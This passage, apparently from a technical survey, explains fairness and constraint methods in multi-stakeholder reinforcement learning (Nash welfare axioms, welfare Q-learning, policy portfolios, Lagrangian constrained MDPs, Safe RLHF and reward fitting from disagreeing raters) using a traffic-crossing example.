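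In Nash's theory of bargaining, zero is what each party gets if they fail to agree. At the crossing, this could be each group's return with the lights switched off, say 5 points for drivers and 1 for pedestrians. Measured from there, cars-first gains drivers 5 and pedestrians 1, while balanced gains them 1 and 4, so cars-first wins because its gains multiply to 5 rather than 4. Walkers-first drops out because drivers would rather have no lights. The result favors drivers because they manage fairly well without an agreement. That makes sense if the two groups are negotiating and either can walk away. A town that wants a fair crossing has less reason to reward drivers for coping without lights.

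### Four axioms for Nash welfare

Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, argue that Nash welfare is the only formula that meets four basic requirements. They apply these axioms to rules that score a policy by each stakeholder's average return:

1. *Pareto optimality.* If one policy is at least as good as another for everyone and better for someone, it scores higher.
2. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality.* The ranking of two policies depends only on the ratio between each stakeholder's returns under them.
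3. *Anonymity.* Swapping the stakeholders' reward functions leaves the score unchanged.
4. *Continuity.* If policy B scores between policies A and C, some mixture of A and C scores the same as B.

The theorem shows that when every state has at least four actions, any rule that satisfies all four axioms must rank policies exactly as Nash welfare does. The minimum fails the first two axioms, while generalised Gini with positive, shrinking weights fails only the second.

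The minimum fails the first axiom because it gives (1, 1) and (1, 2) the same score. A designer can fix this by breaking ties with the next-lowest return, but the new rule fails continuity. It ranks (1, 5) below (2, 2) and above (0, 0), yet no mixture of (2, 2) and (0, 0) ties with (1, 5). Few people would reject a rule only for failing continuity. Nash welfare also fails the first axiom if anyone's return can be zero, since (0, 5) and (0, 10) both score zero, so the theorem applies only when all returns are positive.

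The anonymity axiom gives two groups the same influence even if one has ten times as many members. Raising each group's return to a power that reflects its size would violate the axiom.

Switching from balanced to cars-first multiplies the drivers' return by 5/3 and the pedestrians' by 2/5. The second axiom requires the same decision for every switch with these ratios, including one that takes drivers from 0.06 to 0.1 and pedestrians from 500 to 200. If both groups' points measured minutes of waiting avoided, many people would want to treat the two switches differently.

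The axiom's name can also mislead. The sum, the minimum and the Gini rule satisfy independence in its ordinary sense, since they compare two policies without looking at any others. They fail the axiom because it adds a requirement about ratios. Mandal and Gan's counterexample to the minimum multiplies one stakeholder's rewards by four, which reverses the ranking, as at the crossing. Someone who thinks the stakeholders' units have nothing in common will regard the reversal as a flaw, but someone who thinks the units are comparable will see it as a sensible response to new information about who is worse off. The theorem gives the second person no reason to prefer Nash welfare.

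Mandal and Gan also prove a guarantee that doesn't depend on accepting the axioms. If the agent can choose at random, the policy with the highest Nash welfare gives each of the n stakeholders at least 1/n of what they would get under the policy with the highest minimum. Their proof supports an even stronger claim. At the Nash optimum, no small shift towards another policy can raise the product. For any other policy, with returns V₁ to Vₙ, this implies

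V₁/V₁* + … + Vₙ/Vₙ* ≤ n,

where the starred returns are those of the Nash policy. None of the terms is negative, so none can exceed n. Each stakeholder therefore gets at least 1/n of their return under any policy, including their own favourite. At the crossing, this guarantees each group half of its best possible return.

With many stakeholders, the guarantee is weak. In an example adapted from Mandal and Gan, an agent acts for ten people. One action gives everybody 0.01, while the other gives nine people 1 and the tenth almost nothing. Under the minimum rule, the agent always takes the first action. Under Nash welfare, it takes the second about 90% of the time, which gives nine people about 0.9 each and the tenth 0.001. Compared with the minimum rule, nine people get about 90 times as much and the tenth gets 90% less. Many would accept that trade, but not if the tenth person needed the 0.01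 to survive.

### Scoring averages or single episodes

When returns vary between episodes, a designer can apply a welfare function W either after or before averaging. Let G be the list of stakeholders' returns from one episode, and E the average over episodes. The *scalarised expected returns* approach, W(E[G]), averages each stakeholder's returns and then scores the averages. The *expected scalarised returns* approach, E[W(G)], scores each episode and then averages the scores. A weighted sum gives the same result either way, but other formulas do not. *AETDICE* (2026) describes the two approaches as separate branches of research, with different optimal policies and different ways of finding them.

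At the crossing, Nash welfare favours a lottery if the town scores each group's average, but favours balanced if it scores each hour separately. A lottery that uses cars-first about 52% of the time and walkers-first otherwise gives drivers an average of 6.14 and pedestrians 5.38. The product of these averages is 33.0, the highest of any lottery between the two, against 30 for balanced. When each hour is scored separately, by the square root of the product, the lottery gets 4.47 in a cars-first hour and 4.24 in a walkers-first hour, while balanced gets 5.48 every hour.

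Fan and colleagues prefer to score each episode rather than average returns. They compare a coin toss that gives one of two users 1 point and the other nothing with a policy that always gives each user slightly less than half a point. The coin toss has the higher Nash welfare on average returns, even though each toss leaves one user with nothing. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment* argues instead that only scores based on average returns properly guarantee fairness.

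The crossing gives some support to the second view. The lottery's hourly scores average 4.36, less than the 4.47 that cars-first scores every hour. If the balanced option were unavailable, a rule that scored each hour separately would therefore always put drivers first, because it doesn't account for who benefited in earlier hours, and pedestrians who crossed there every day would never get priority.

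Scoring average returns can rank a lottery above every policy in it, which conflicts with Harsanyi's premise about lotteries. If a rule scores each episode separately instead, it can give different scores to policies with the same average returns, contrary to his premise about indifference. Such a rule can even rank a policy lower when it gives everyone a higher average return, as it does when it ranks the balanced policy above the lottery.

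Scoring single episodes also makes the exact formula matter more. Nash welfare and its logarithm rank fixed outcomes the same way, but they can rank policies differently when outcomes vary between episodes. For example, one policy might always give two groups (4, 4), while another gives them (1, 1) half the time and (9, 9) the other half. The average geometric mean is 4 for the first policy and 5 for the second, but the average logarithm of that mean is 1.39 for the first and 1.10 for the second. The groups are equal in every episode, so the two versions differ here only in how they treat risk.

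*Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) bases the choice between the two kinds of scoring on whether people experience a policy once or many times. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) points out that one problem may call for both kinds, and may also involve harms that happen in a single step. For example, several gentle bumps in a car don't cause the same injury as one violent crash, so a designer should calculate the injury from each impact before adding up the results.

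Their main example is a monthly rota for three workers who handle toxic substances. Each day, every worker does one of three tasks, and a worker's dose depends on the task's toxicity and the worker's skill. Without random variation, the most toxic task gives the most skilled worker a dose of 17.5 a day and the other two 28 and 56. In the model, immediate harm rises steeply at a daily dose of around 25, so a rule that scores each day separately keeps the most skilled worker on that task. After 30 days, that worker's total is 525, well above the level of around 400 where monthly harm rises steeply. But moving that worker to another task for a day puts a colleague over the daily level.

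Mertens and colleagues report that scoring days, months and long-run averages separately leads to different rotas. They argue that a responsible employer needs all three at once, and that existing methods don't offer this. The town could need something similar for the crossing if it cares about the longest single wait, how each hour goes and who benefits over the year.

### How hard each version is to learn

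Scoring averages is easier to compute. If the designer knows how the environment works, a program can search over how often a policy takes each action in each state, the same description that Alamdari and colleagues used to rank policies. Finding the best policy under the minimum or Gini rule is then a linear programming problem, and maximizing the logarithm of Nash welfare is similarly manageable.

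An agent that learns from experience has only noisy estimates of the average returns, and putting a noisy estimate into a curved formula gives an answer that is wrong on average. Earlier algorithms needed many extra samples to compensate. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that needs on the order of 1/ε² samples to get within ε of the best score, the same rate as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

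Mandal and Gan found that the minimum and Gini rules are easier to learn than Nash welfare, for which their bound on the total shortfall during learning grows exponentially with the number of stakeholders, n. However, they use the product without taking its nth root, and over H steps with rewards of at most 1, the product can be as large as Hⁿ. As a share of that maximum, the bound grows only in proportion to n.

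Scoring single episodes is much harder. Fan and colleagues show this by turning the known problem of dividing indivisible items among people into a reinforcement learning task. The agent sees the items one at a time and chooses who gets each one. That person's reward is the item's value to them, and everyone else's reward is zero. A complete policy is then a division of the items, and the two have the same Nash welfare. Computer scientists have already proved that the division problem is *APX-hard*, which means that, for some fixed margin, no efficient algorithm can always get within that margin of the best answer unless a widely believed conjecture in computing is false.

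So the learning task is also APX-hard, even when it is deterministic and the agent knows everything about it. This result is about the worst case as the numbers of people and items grow, so it doesn't show that a crossing with two groups is difficult.

### Why the agent needs a memory

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent that can see the current state doesn't need a record of past rewards, but under a welfare function that scores episodes, the best action can depend on who has already benefited. In another example from Fan and colleagues, one of n users, chosen at random, first receives a point. The agent then chooses one user to leave out and gives everyone else a point. If it remembers who received the first point, it leaves that user out, so everyone finishes with 1 and Nash welfare is 1. Without memory, it guesses correctly only one time in n, and a wrong guess leaves someone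 with nothing, which makes Nash welfare 0. With ten users, average Nash welfare is 1 with memory and 0.1 without.

Their algorithm, *Welfare Q-learning*, adds this memory to Q-learning. It keeps a table with a list of numbers for each action in each state, which predict how much reward each user will receive from then on. It also keeps a running total of the rewards each user has received so far in the episode. At each step, the agent

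1. adds the running totals to the predictions for each available action, applies the welfare function to the results and takes the action with the highest score, apart from occasional random exploration;
2. observes the reward vector and the next state;
3. finds the action in the next state whose predicted future rewards have the highest welfare;
4. moves its prediction for the action it just took towards the reward it received plus the discounted predictions for that next action;
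5. adds the new rewards to the running totals.

The third step ignores the past rewards that the first step takes into account. The table therefore predicts what would happen if the agent ignored past rewards from the next time step onwards, which it doesn't. Fan and colleagues treat these predictions as cautious estimates and don't claim that the resulting policy is optimal.

The claimed proof that the predictions settle down assumes that two nearly identical tables always produce nearly identical updates, which is not true when actions tie. For example, if the predictions for two users are (9, 1) under one action and (1, 9) under another, both actions have the same Nash welfare. A tiny change in either can then switch the target from one to the other and move each user's prediction by 8. The algorithm may still work well in practice, but the proof doesn't establish that its predictions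 always settle.

In Fan and colleagues' first test, a taxi carries passengers along several routes and earns a separate reward for each route. Welfare Q-learning had higher average Nash welfare than three alternatives. The weighted sum earned the most in total but had the lowest Nash welfare, because no set of weights led it to serve every route. Switching to a new route every 227 steps did almost as well as Welfare Q-learning. Using the same table without the running totals did worse.

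In the second test, gold, gems and swords appeared at random, and taking turns worked less well because the agent skipped nearby items. When the researchers raised the value of a sword to 50, the weighted-sum agent started collecting swords and neglected gems, while the Nash agent collected roughly the same mix as before. They didn't compare their algorithm with one that scores average returns, so the tests can't show how much scoring individual episodes contributed.

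Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, point out that an agent with this kind of memory must keep receiving rewards after training ends, even if it has stopped learning, because it needs them to update its running totals. In a video game, the rewards are still available, but elsewhere they can require equipment that other agents don't need. A robot may have trained with thermal cameras and motion sensors that its owner doesn't have. A traffic controller trained in a simulator can look up how long each pedestrian has waited, but on a real street it needs a sensor to count them, which can break.

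Vamplew and Foale suggest training a second model to predict the missing rewards, although this changes which policy is best. In their example, the first step randomly gives two objectives either (4, 0) or (0, 4), and the agent then chooses which objective gets another 4. Each episode's score is the lower of the two totals. An agent that sees the first reward always brings both objectives to 4. The second model can only predict the average first reward, (2, 2), so an agent that relies on it chooses wrongly half the time and scores 2 on average. If a different first action reliably led to (3, 3), this agent would do better to take it, but it learns this only if its developers also use the predicted rewards during training. Developers should therefore decide before training which rewards the agent will be able to observe.

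Scoring average returns can avoid the need for memory. If the agent can choose at random, Mandal and Gan's method finds a best policy that depends only on the current state and time step. But *Inference-Time Policy Alignment*, which also scores averages, uses the rewards received so far to adjust an existing policy during deployment.

### A short list of policies instead of one formula

Officials who agree that inequality matters may still disagree about how much, and few could say whether they prefer p = 0 or p = −2. Kim and colleagues propose a *portfolio*, a small set of policies that includes a good one for every p from −∞ to 1. The designer chooses a guarantee g, such as 90%, and for every p, at least one policy in the portfolio must reach at least that share of the best available score.

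The algorithm starts near the minimum rule, at p₀ = −ln n / ln(1/g), where n is the number of stakeholders and g is the guarantee. With 12 stakeholders and a 90% guarantee, p₀ is about −23.6. The best policy at p₀ also meets the guarantee at every lower p. The algorithm then looks for a higher p up to which this policy still meets the guarantee, and adds the best policy at that new p to the portfolio. It repeats this until p reaches 1.

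The search is possible because a policy's p-mean never falls as p rises. Suppose a policy's score at p = a is at least 90% of the best score at a higher value, p = b. Between a and b, the policy's score can't be lower than it was at a, and the best score can't be higher than it is at b. The policy therefore scores at least 90% of the best throughout the range, and the program needs to check only the ends.

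Of the three policies at the crossing, balanced alone is enough. It is the best policy up to p = 0.66, and at p = 1 it scores 5.5, which is 92% of the cars-first score of 6.

In general, the maximum size of a portfolio depends on the guarantee and on the ratio between the largest and smallest rewards, however many stakeholders there are. With a 90% guarantee and a ratio of ten, the theory allows for about 45 policies. Kim and colleagues needed far fewer in three experiments:

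- *Disaster relief.* An agency divides limited aid between 12 invented clusters of neighbourhoods, which differ in income, population density and distance from infrastructure. A cluster's unmet need may grow if the agency sends too little. The researchers generated 10,000 policies from priorities such as "lowest income first" and "highest unmet need first".
- *Maternal health.* ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit organisation, sends weekly recorded health messages to mothers, and health workers can phone a limited number of them to encourage them to listen. Using data on 2,100 women, the researchers simulated 12 weeks of calls under 200 policies. Each policy came from a reward function that a language model wrote to favour particular ages, incomes or levels of education.
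- *Taxi.* A taxi serves four routes on a six-by-six grid, with policies trained by Welfare Q-learning.

The first two experiments score average returns, and the third scores single episodes. The table shows how close each portfolio came to the best available score at the value of p it covered worst.

| Policies in portfolio | Disaster relief | Maternal health | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.6% | 92.4% | 66% |
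| 2 | 90.4% | 98.2% | 61% |
| 3 | 93.7% | 98.2% | 97% |
| 5 | 100.0% | 99.4% | – |
| 7 | – | 100.0% | – |
| 8 | – | – | 87% |
| 10 | – | – | 99% |

The taxi results don't improve steadily, which Kim and colleagues attribute to randomness in training. The formal guarantee doesn't cover this case, because the theory assumes that every reward is positive, while the taxi earns nothing on most steps and loses points for invalid pick-ups.

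Choosing values of p at random worked nearly as well in the small disaster-relief portfolios, reaching 89.0% with two policies. It did much worse with three taxi policies, reaching 65% compared with the main algorithm's 97%. However, the main algorithm had to search for a best policy 144 times to build the ten-policy taxi portfolio. A version that picks each new p from the range that seems worst covered reached 92% with ten searches.

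These percentages compare each portfolio with the policies the researchers had already prepared. A score of 100% in the maternal health experiment means seven policies did as well as the full set of 200 at every p tested. If none of the 200 served a group of women well, the portfolio couldn't either. The experiment was a simulation based on past data, so it doesn't show how women would respond if ARMMAN adopted one of the policies.

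### Choosing from a portfolio

A portfolio lets people compare outcomes without having to understand p. For the maternal health programme, Kim and colleagues present three policies, with charts showing how each age and education group would do compared with the default policy. Health workers can use the charts to discuss whether helping one group justifies doing less for another. They still have to choose a policy, and the portfolio provides no basis for preferring one p to another.

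A portfolio that covers every p can still miss reasonable disagreements about the exchange rate between the groups' points. With the original points at the crossing, walkers-first is never the only best policy, whatever the value of p. If the town doubles pedestrians' points, walkers-first has the highest sum and balanced reaches only 80% of it, so a portfolio with a 90% guarantee needs both. Cars-first is then never the best policy. Two officials who agreed on the whole range of p but disagreed about the exchange rate would therefore receive different portfolios, each leaving out one group's favourite policy.

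All p-means also treat the stakeholders alike. An official who wants to prioritize a group because of past neglect, and not just because its current return is low, would need to add weights.

The definition of each stakeholder's reward can matter even more. In the disaster-relief experiment, half of a cluster's reward is the fraction of its initial need that the agency meets, and the other half is its share of the total aid. One cluster has 36 people and needs 50 units of aid, while another has 2,782 people and needs 950. Fifty units would meet all of the small cluster's need but only about 5% of the large one's. The sum of the rewards therefore favours the small cluster, although the large one has 77 times as many people. An agency that wanted to count people equally would have to change the rewards before it built the portfolio.

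## Costs treated as limits instead of negative rewards

A town that can't agree on a formula for combining the groups' returns may still agree that pedestrians should get some minimum. It can treat harm to pedestrians in three ways:

- *A fixed price.* The controller loses a set number of points for each unit of harm, so a large enough reward can justify any amount of it.
- *A limit.* The controller considers only policies that keep the harm within a set level, and picks the one with the highest reward.
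- *Absolute priority.* The controller reduces the harm as far as possible, and uses the reward only to break ties.

At the crossing, each treatment leads to a different policy. If one pedestrian point is worth one driver point, cars-first wins by 12 to 11. If pedestrians must get at least 5 points, only the balanced and walkers-first policies qualify, and balanced wins because it is better for drivers. If pedestrians have absolute priority, walkers-first wins because it gives them 9 points.

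### How an algorithm meets a limit

The standard model for limits is the *constrained Markov decision process*. It adds cost functions to an ordinary Markov decision process, each with a limit bᵢ. If Cᵢ(π) is the expected total of cost i under policy π, the task is to

maximize V(π) subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ bᵢ for every i.

Researchers abbreviate "constrained Markov decision process" as CMDP, but CMDP can also mean "contextual Markov decision process", in which features of the situation change the environment. A minimum return can be written as a cost limit by reversing the signs. For example, requiring pedestrians' return to average at least 5 is the same as requiring a cost equal to minus that return to average at most −5.

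Many algorithms use the *Lagrangian method*, which combines the reward and the limit in one expression:

L(π, λ) = V_drivers(π) + λ · (V_pedestrians(π) − 5).

Here λ is the *multiplier*, a price that can't be negative. The algorithm repeats two steps:

1. *Policy update.* It holds λ fixed and improves the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning. The reward is the drivers' points plus λ times the pedestrians' points.
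2. *Multiplier update.* It measures the pedestrians' average return under the new policy and replaces λ with max(0, λ − η · (V_pedestrians − 5)). The price rises when pedestrians get less than 5 and falls when they get more. The step size η sets how fast it moves.

Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 0.1 and the controller always finds the best policy for the current λ. Cars-first scores 10 + 2λ and walkers-first scores 2 + 9λ. Balanced never scores highest, so the controller switches directly between the other two when λ crosses 8/7, or about 1.14.

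| Hour | λ | Policy | Pedestrians' return | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | Cars-first | 2 | +0.3 each hour |
| 5 | 1.2 | Walkers-first | 9 | −0.4 |
| 6–7 | 0.8, 1.1 | Cars-first | 2 | +0.3 each hour |
| 8 | 1.4 | Walkers-first | 9 | −0.4 |
| 9 | 1.0 | Cars-first | 2 | +0.3 |
| 10 | 1.3 | Walkers-first | 9 | −0.4 |
| 11 | 0.9 | Cars-first | 2 | +0.3 |
| 12 | 1.2 | Walkers-first | 9 | −0.4 |

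From hour 5, the pattern repeats every seven hours, with four hours of cars-first and three of walkers-first. Pedestrians average exactly 5 and drivers average 6.57. A lottery that uses cars-first with probability 4/7 gives the same averages. No lottery that meets the minimum gives drivers more, because using cars-first more often would take pedestrians below 5.

In other problems, the multiplier settles at one value, and the best policy for that value exactly meets the limit. If the limit is easy to meet, the multiplier falls to 0 and the limit has no effect. If no policy can meet it, the multiplier keeps growing, which engineers can use as a warning sign.

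At the crossing, the policy never settles. An engineer who stops training and installs the latest version gets a policy that puts either cars or walkers first, and neither is the solution. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) reports the same behaviour in a patrol problem. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and otherwise as much time as possible in a third place between them. For any fixed weights on the two requirements, either the agent ignores one of them or all policies score equally.

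Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this problem by training a policy that takes the multipliers as an input, then continuing to update the multipliers after training ends. Each multiplier records how far the agent has fallen short of a requirement. They prove that the long-run averages meet every limit if some policy could meet them all with some margin. In a larger simulation with four regions, all 100 runs met the requirements. Like an agent that remembers past rewards, a traffic controller of this kind would need to keep measuring pedestrians' returns on the street.

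### The price implied by a limit

The multiplier stays close to 8/7 because drivers lose 8/7 of a point when the pedestrians' minimum rises by one point. If the town raises that minimum from 5 to 6, the share of cars-first hours falls from 4/7 to 3/7 and the drivers' average falls from 6.57 to 5.43.

This penalty can't replace the limit, even if its value is known. As with fixed weights, the controller would always choose cars-first at any penalty below 8/7 and walkers-first at any penalty above it. At exactly 8/7, a lottery that meets the limit would score the same as one that breaks it.

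A fixed penalty can work if it applies only to the shortfall. Suppose the controller loses a set amount for each point by which the pedestrians' average falls below 5, and gains nothing when the average is higher. Any penalty above 8/7 per point makes a 4/7 chance of cars-first the best choice. Without lotteries, any penalty above 4/3 makes balanced the best. The engineer therefore needs a large enough penalty, but not one exact value. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models and shows that a large enough fixed penalty keeps the average excess over the limit within a chosen tolerance.

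In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) compared a limit with fixed penalty weights. They trained a two-class classifier to be as accurate as possible while giving one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spread over six orders of magnitude, then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a multiplier.

| | Fixed price | Adjustable multiplier |
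|---|---|---|
| Settings that came within one percentage point of 70% | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Accuracy | 74% at the closest price | 84% at the limit |

The 14 lowest penalty weights left the average probability between about 50% and 54%, and the six highest raised it to 75% or more. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might find a weight that works, so the experiment shows that limits are easier to tune but doesn't rule out a penalty weight that matches them. The experiment also didn't involve reinforcement learning. The multiplier added about 5% to the time for one training run, much less than the time needed to repeat the run to search for a penalty weight.

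### Limits on harm from language models

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) brought this method to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model using a reward model fitted to people's comparisons of its answers. When someone asks for help with a crime, a full answer is more helpful to that person, while a refusal protects everyone else. A rater who makes a single comparison has to choose between these interests.

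Dai and colleagues instead asked crowdworkers to rank pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to label each answer safe or unsafe after considering 14 kinds of harm. They fitted a reward model to the helpfulness rankings and a cost model to the harmlessness rankings and safety labels, with costs above zero meant to indicate unsafe answers. They then trained the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost within a limit, and adjusted the multiplier on cost during training.

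After three rounds, the share of harmful answers to the test prompts had fallen from 53.08% for the starting model to 2.45% for the final one. The researchers also added new prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, so the fall doesn't isolate the effect of the limit. A more direct test compared the limit with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. The lowest and highest weights improved one aim at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 brought smaller improvements than the limit, as judged by the language model GPT-4. As in the classification experiment, a better weight may lie between the ones they tried.

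Later work keeps the separate reward and cost models but applies the limit differently. *Safe RLHF-V* extends the method to multimodal models. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off while the language model generates answers, without changing the model itself.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier et al., 2025) addresses the risk that a model meets the limit only by luck. The developer chooses a limit and an acceptable chance of exceeding it. The algorithm trains the model under a stricter limit, then tests it on prompts set aside for this purpose. It releases the model only if a statistical upper bound on the average cost is within the original limit, and otherwise reports "No Solution Found". The test accounts for uncertainty about the average cost, but a model whose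 average is within the limit can still give some very harmful answers.

### Rare but severe harm

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but they couldn't guarantee this for every possible answer, so they limited the average cost instead. Suppose a model gives 999 answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 900. Its average cost is about −0.1, which meets a limit of 0, even though the other 999 answers do nothing for the person harmed by the last one.

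The lottery at the crossing has the same weakness, so if the town requires at least 5 for pedestrians in every hour, the controller must use the balanced option.

An agent can enforce a limit within each episode by tracking how much cost it has already caused. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method that gives a reward of minus infinity once the total passes the limit. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) finds that an infinite penalty rules out any policy that might break the limit, while finite penalties can represent limits on the average or on the worst few per cent of outcomes. An infinite penalty may leave no policy to choose from if accidents are possible whatever the agent does. Pandit and colleagues also use an average limit, because they expect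 training against the single worst answer to be brittle.

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) seek a compromise by comparing the new model's whole range of costs with the original model's. Ideally, the new model's worst 1% of answers would be no worse than the original's worst 1%, and the same would hold at every other point in the range. They report that their method produces less harmful answers than Safe RLHF and is similarly helpful.

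However, the training condition is weaker than this ideal. It adds up the improvements across the range and leaves out any part where the new model is worse. A model could meet it by making many mild harms milder while its worst answers became more harmful. Developers can reduce this risk by giving more weight to improvements among the worst answers, but they then have to decide how much more a severe harm should count.

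### Who sets the limit

Limits avoid one difficulty in comparing stakeholders, because the town can set the pedestrians' minimum on their own scale without converting their points into drivers' points. If it doubles both the pedestrians' points and their minimum, the same policies comply. Ramirez and colleagues add that a limit is a public claim that others can check and dispute, whereas an engineer can lower a penalty weight and describe the change as routine tuning.

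But the level of the minimum still determines how much one group gives up for another. Without lotteries, raising the pedestrians' minimum from 5 to 5.1 changes the policy from balanced to walkers-first and cuts the drivers' return from 6 to 2. The town also has to decide whose return to maximize and whose to protect with a minimum. With lotteries, a minimum of 5 for pedestrians gives average returns of 6.57 for drivers and 5 for pedestrians, while a minimum of 5 for drivers gives 6.38 for pedestrians and 5 for drivers. Once the controller meets one group's minimum, all the remaining benefit goes to the group whose return it maximizes.

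Giving both groups a minimum can make the problem impossible. No lottery at the crossing gives both groups 6, because the highest return they can both get is 5.73. If the controller is trained to meet both minimums anyway, both multipliers keep growing, and their step sizes affect which group falls further short. With equal step sizes, drivers average about 5.75 and pedestrians 5.72 in the long run. Doubling the pedestrians' step size changes these to 5.65 and 5.80. The step sizes then act as weights on the two groups, so the town would do better to decide in advance which minimum to relax.

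In language models, the numerical limit can also be hard to interpret. Chittepu and colleagues fit their 2025 cost model only to comparisons between answers. Adding 1 to every cost leaves those comparisons unchanged, but can push a language model that met a limit of 0 above it. The comparisons therefore don't determine what a cost of 0 means, so developers need other evidence to decide where unacceptable harm begins.

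Safe RLHF uses the safe and unsafe labels for this purpose, but Pandit and colleagues show that the comparisons can outweigh them. In one of their examples, someone writing a book asks how a character could pick a lock. The answer says this isn't realistic without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. Safe RLHF's cost model scores this answer 0.80, well into the unsafe range.

### Absolute priority and loss aversion

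Once the controller meets a limit, it gets no reward for reducing harm further. Suppose engineers find a new policy, quick-crossing, that gives drivers 5.9 and pedestrians 8. If pedestrians must get at least 5 and lotteries are not allowed, the controller still chooses the balanced policy, which gives drivers 0.1 more and pedestrians 3 less.

Absolute priority for pedestrians would prevent this. Researchers call it *lexicographic* priority because it considers drivers only when two policies are equally good for pedestrians, just as a dictionary considers the second letters of two words only when the first letters match. But this lets any gain for pedestrians, however small, outweigh any loss for drivers. The controller would choose walkers-first over a policy worth 10 to drivers and 8.9 to pedestrians, even though drivers would lose 8 points and pedestrians would gain only 0.1.

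*Thresholded* priority counts the pedestrians' return only up to a threshold, then considers the drivers' return. With a threshold of 5, it picks the balanced policy, as the limit does. If no policy can reach the threshold, thresholded priority still ranks the policies by how close they come, while the constrained problem has no solution.

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, propose replacing the threshold with a smooth curve. They argue that designers may not know the right threshold in advance, and that a gradual decline in priority may fit people's values better than a sudden drop to nothing. Their *loss-averse* function converts each objective's value x into a score and adds up the scores:

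f(x) = ln(x + 1) when x is above 0, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise.

A gain of 3 adds about 1.4 to the total, while a loss of 3 subtracts about 19. Large losses therefore dominate the decision, but small ones don't rule a policy out. The table applies the function to the crossing, measuring each group's gains and losses from a return of 5. It includes quick-crossing and another invented policy, long-green.

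| Policy | Drivers | Pedestrians | Meets a minimum of 5 for pedestrians | Loss-averse score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick-crossing | 5.9 | 8 | Yes | 2.03 |
| Long-green | 9 | 4.9 | No | 1.50 |
| Balanced | 6 | 5 | Yes | 0.69 |
| Cars-first | 10 | 2 | No | −17.3 |
| Walkers-first | 2 | 9 | Yes | −17.5 |

Quick-crossing now beats balanced, because benefits to pedestrians above 5 still count. Long-green also beats balanced, because drivers gain 3 points while pedestrians fall only 0.1 below the reference level. A strict limit would reject long-green. The limit is useful if 5 marks a real danger point, but hard to justify if someone chose 5 because it was a round number.

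Smith and colleagues tested the loss-averse function in a small simulation where an agent carries bottles along a corridor and may drop one, which breaks and can't be recovered. The agent learned faster with this function than with an existing method that sets a threshold on safety. The test used one agent's performance and safety objectives, not the interests of different people, so it offers little evidence about fairness between stakeholders.

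The function also depends heavily on the units and the reference level. If the town doubles the pedestrians' gains and losses, the score for cars-first falls from −17.3 to about −401, while the score for walkers-first rises slightly. Smith and colleagues include a scaling factor for each objective but leave them all at 1 in their experiment. A town using the function would have to choose those factors and set the return below which each group's result counts as a loss.

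## How human feedback sets the weights

Developers often train an agent without writing down any weights, welfare function or limit. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the agent learns from a reward model fitted to raters' comparisons of outputs. When raters disagree, the fitting combines their conflicting choices into one score for each output. This weights different people's preferences against each other, even though nobody has chosen the weights.

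### One reward model for people who disagree

Most developers use the choice model described earlier, known as the Bradley–Terry model, with β fixed at 1. If r(y) is the reward for output y, the chance that a rater prefers A to B is

P = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Training finds the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely. With only two outputs, A and B, the best-fitting reward for A minus that for B is ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the share of choices that went to A. Fitting one reward function for everybody amounts to treating disagreement as inconsistent answers from a single person. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this person a "mythical" user.

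Suppose 60% of raters prefer A by 2 units and 40% prefer B by 6 units, and each of them follows the Bradley–Terry formula with their own preferences. A member of the majority then chooses A 88% of the time, and a member of the minority chooses it 0.25% of the time. Pooling everyone's choices gives

P = 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.53.

The fitted reward for A is therefore about 0.12 higher than the reward for B. But choosing A over B changes average utility by 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 6 = −1.2, so B is better by 1.2 units per person.

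The reversal happens because the curve rises steeply near zero and then flattens, since nobody can choose an output more than 100% of the time. A rater who prefers B by 2 units already chooses it 88% of the time, so tripling that preference adds only 12 percentage points. Even if the minority preferred B by 600 units, A would still get 53% of the choices. The strength of the majority's preference also matters, since B would win if the majority preferred A by less than about 1.6 units.

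The result can also be written as weights. Each group's margin is the chance that a member picks their favourite output minus the chance that they pick the other. This margin is 0.76 for the majority and almost 1 for the minority. Dividing each margin by the strength of the group's preference gives weights of 0.38 and 0.17, so the pooled fit counts one unit of the majority's preference about 2.3 times as much as one unit of the minority's.

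Later training can magnify a small gap in reward. Developers usually penalise the agent for moving away from its starting policy, as measured by KL divergence. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the resulting policy as

π(y) ∝ π_start(y) · e^(k·r(y)),

where a larger k means a weaker penalty. If the agent starts out producing A and B equally often, it produces A 53% of the time at k = 1, 76% at k = 10 and 97% at k = 30. Some developers also replace split judgements with the majority's choice before they fit the reward model, which removes the remaining sign of disagreement.

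### The voting rule behind the fit

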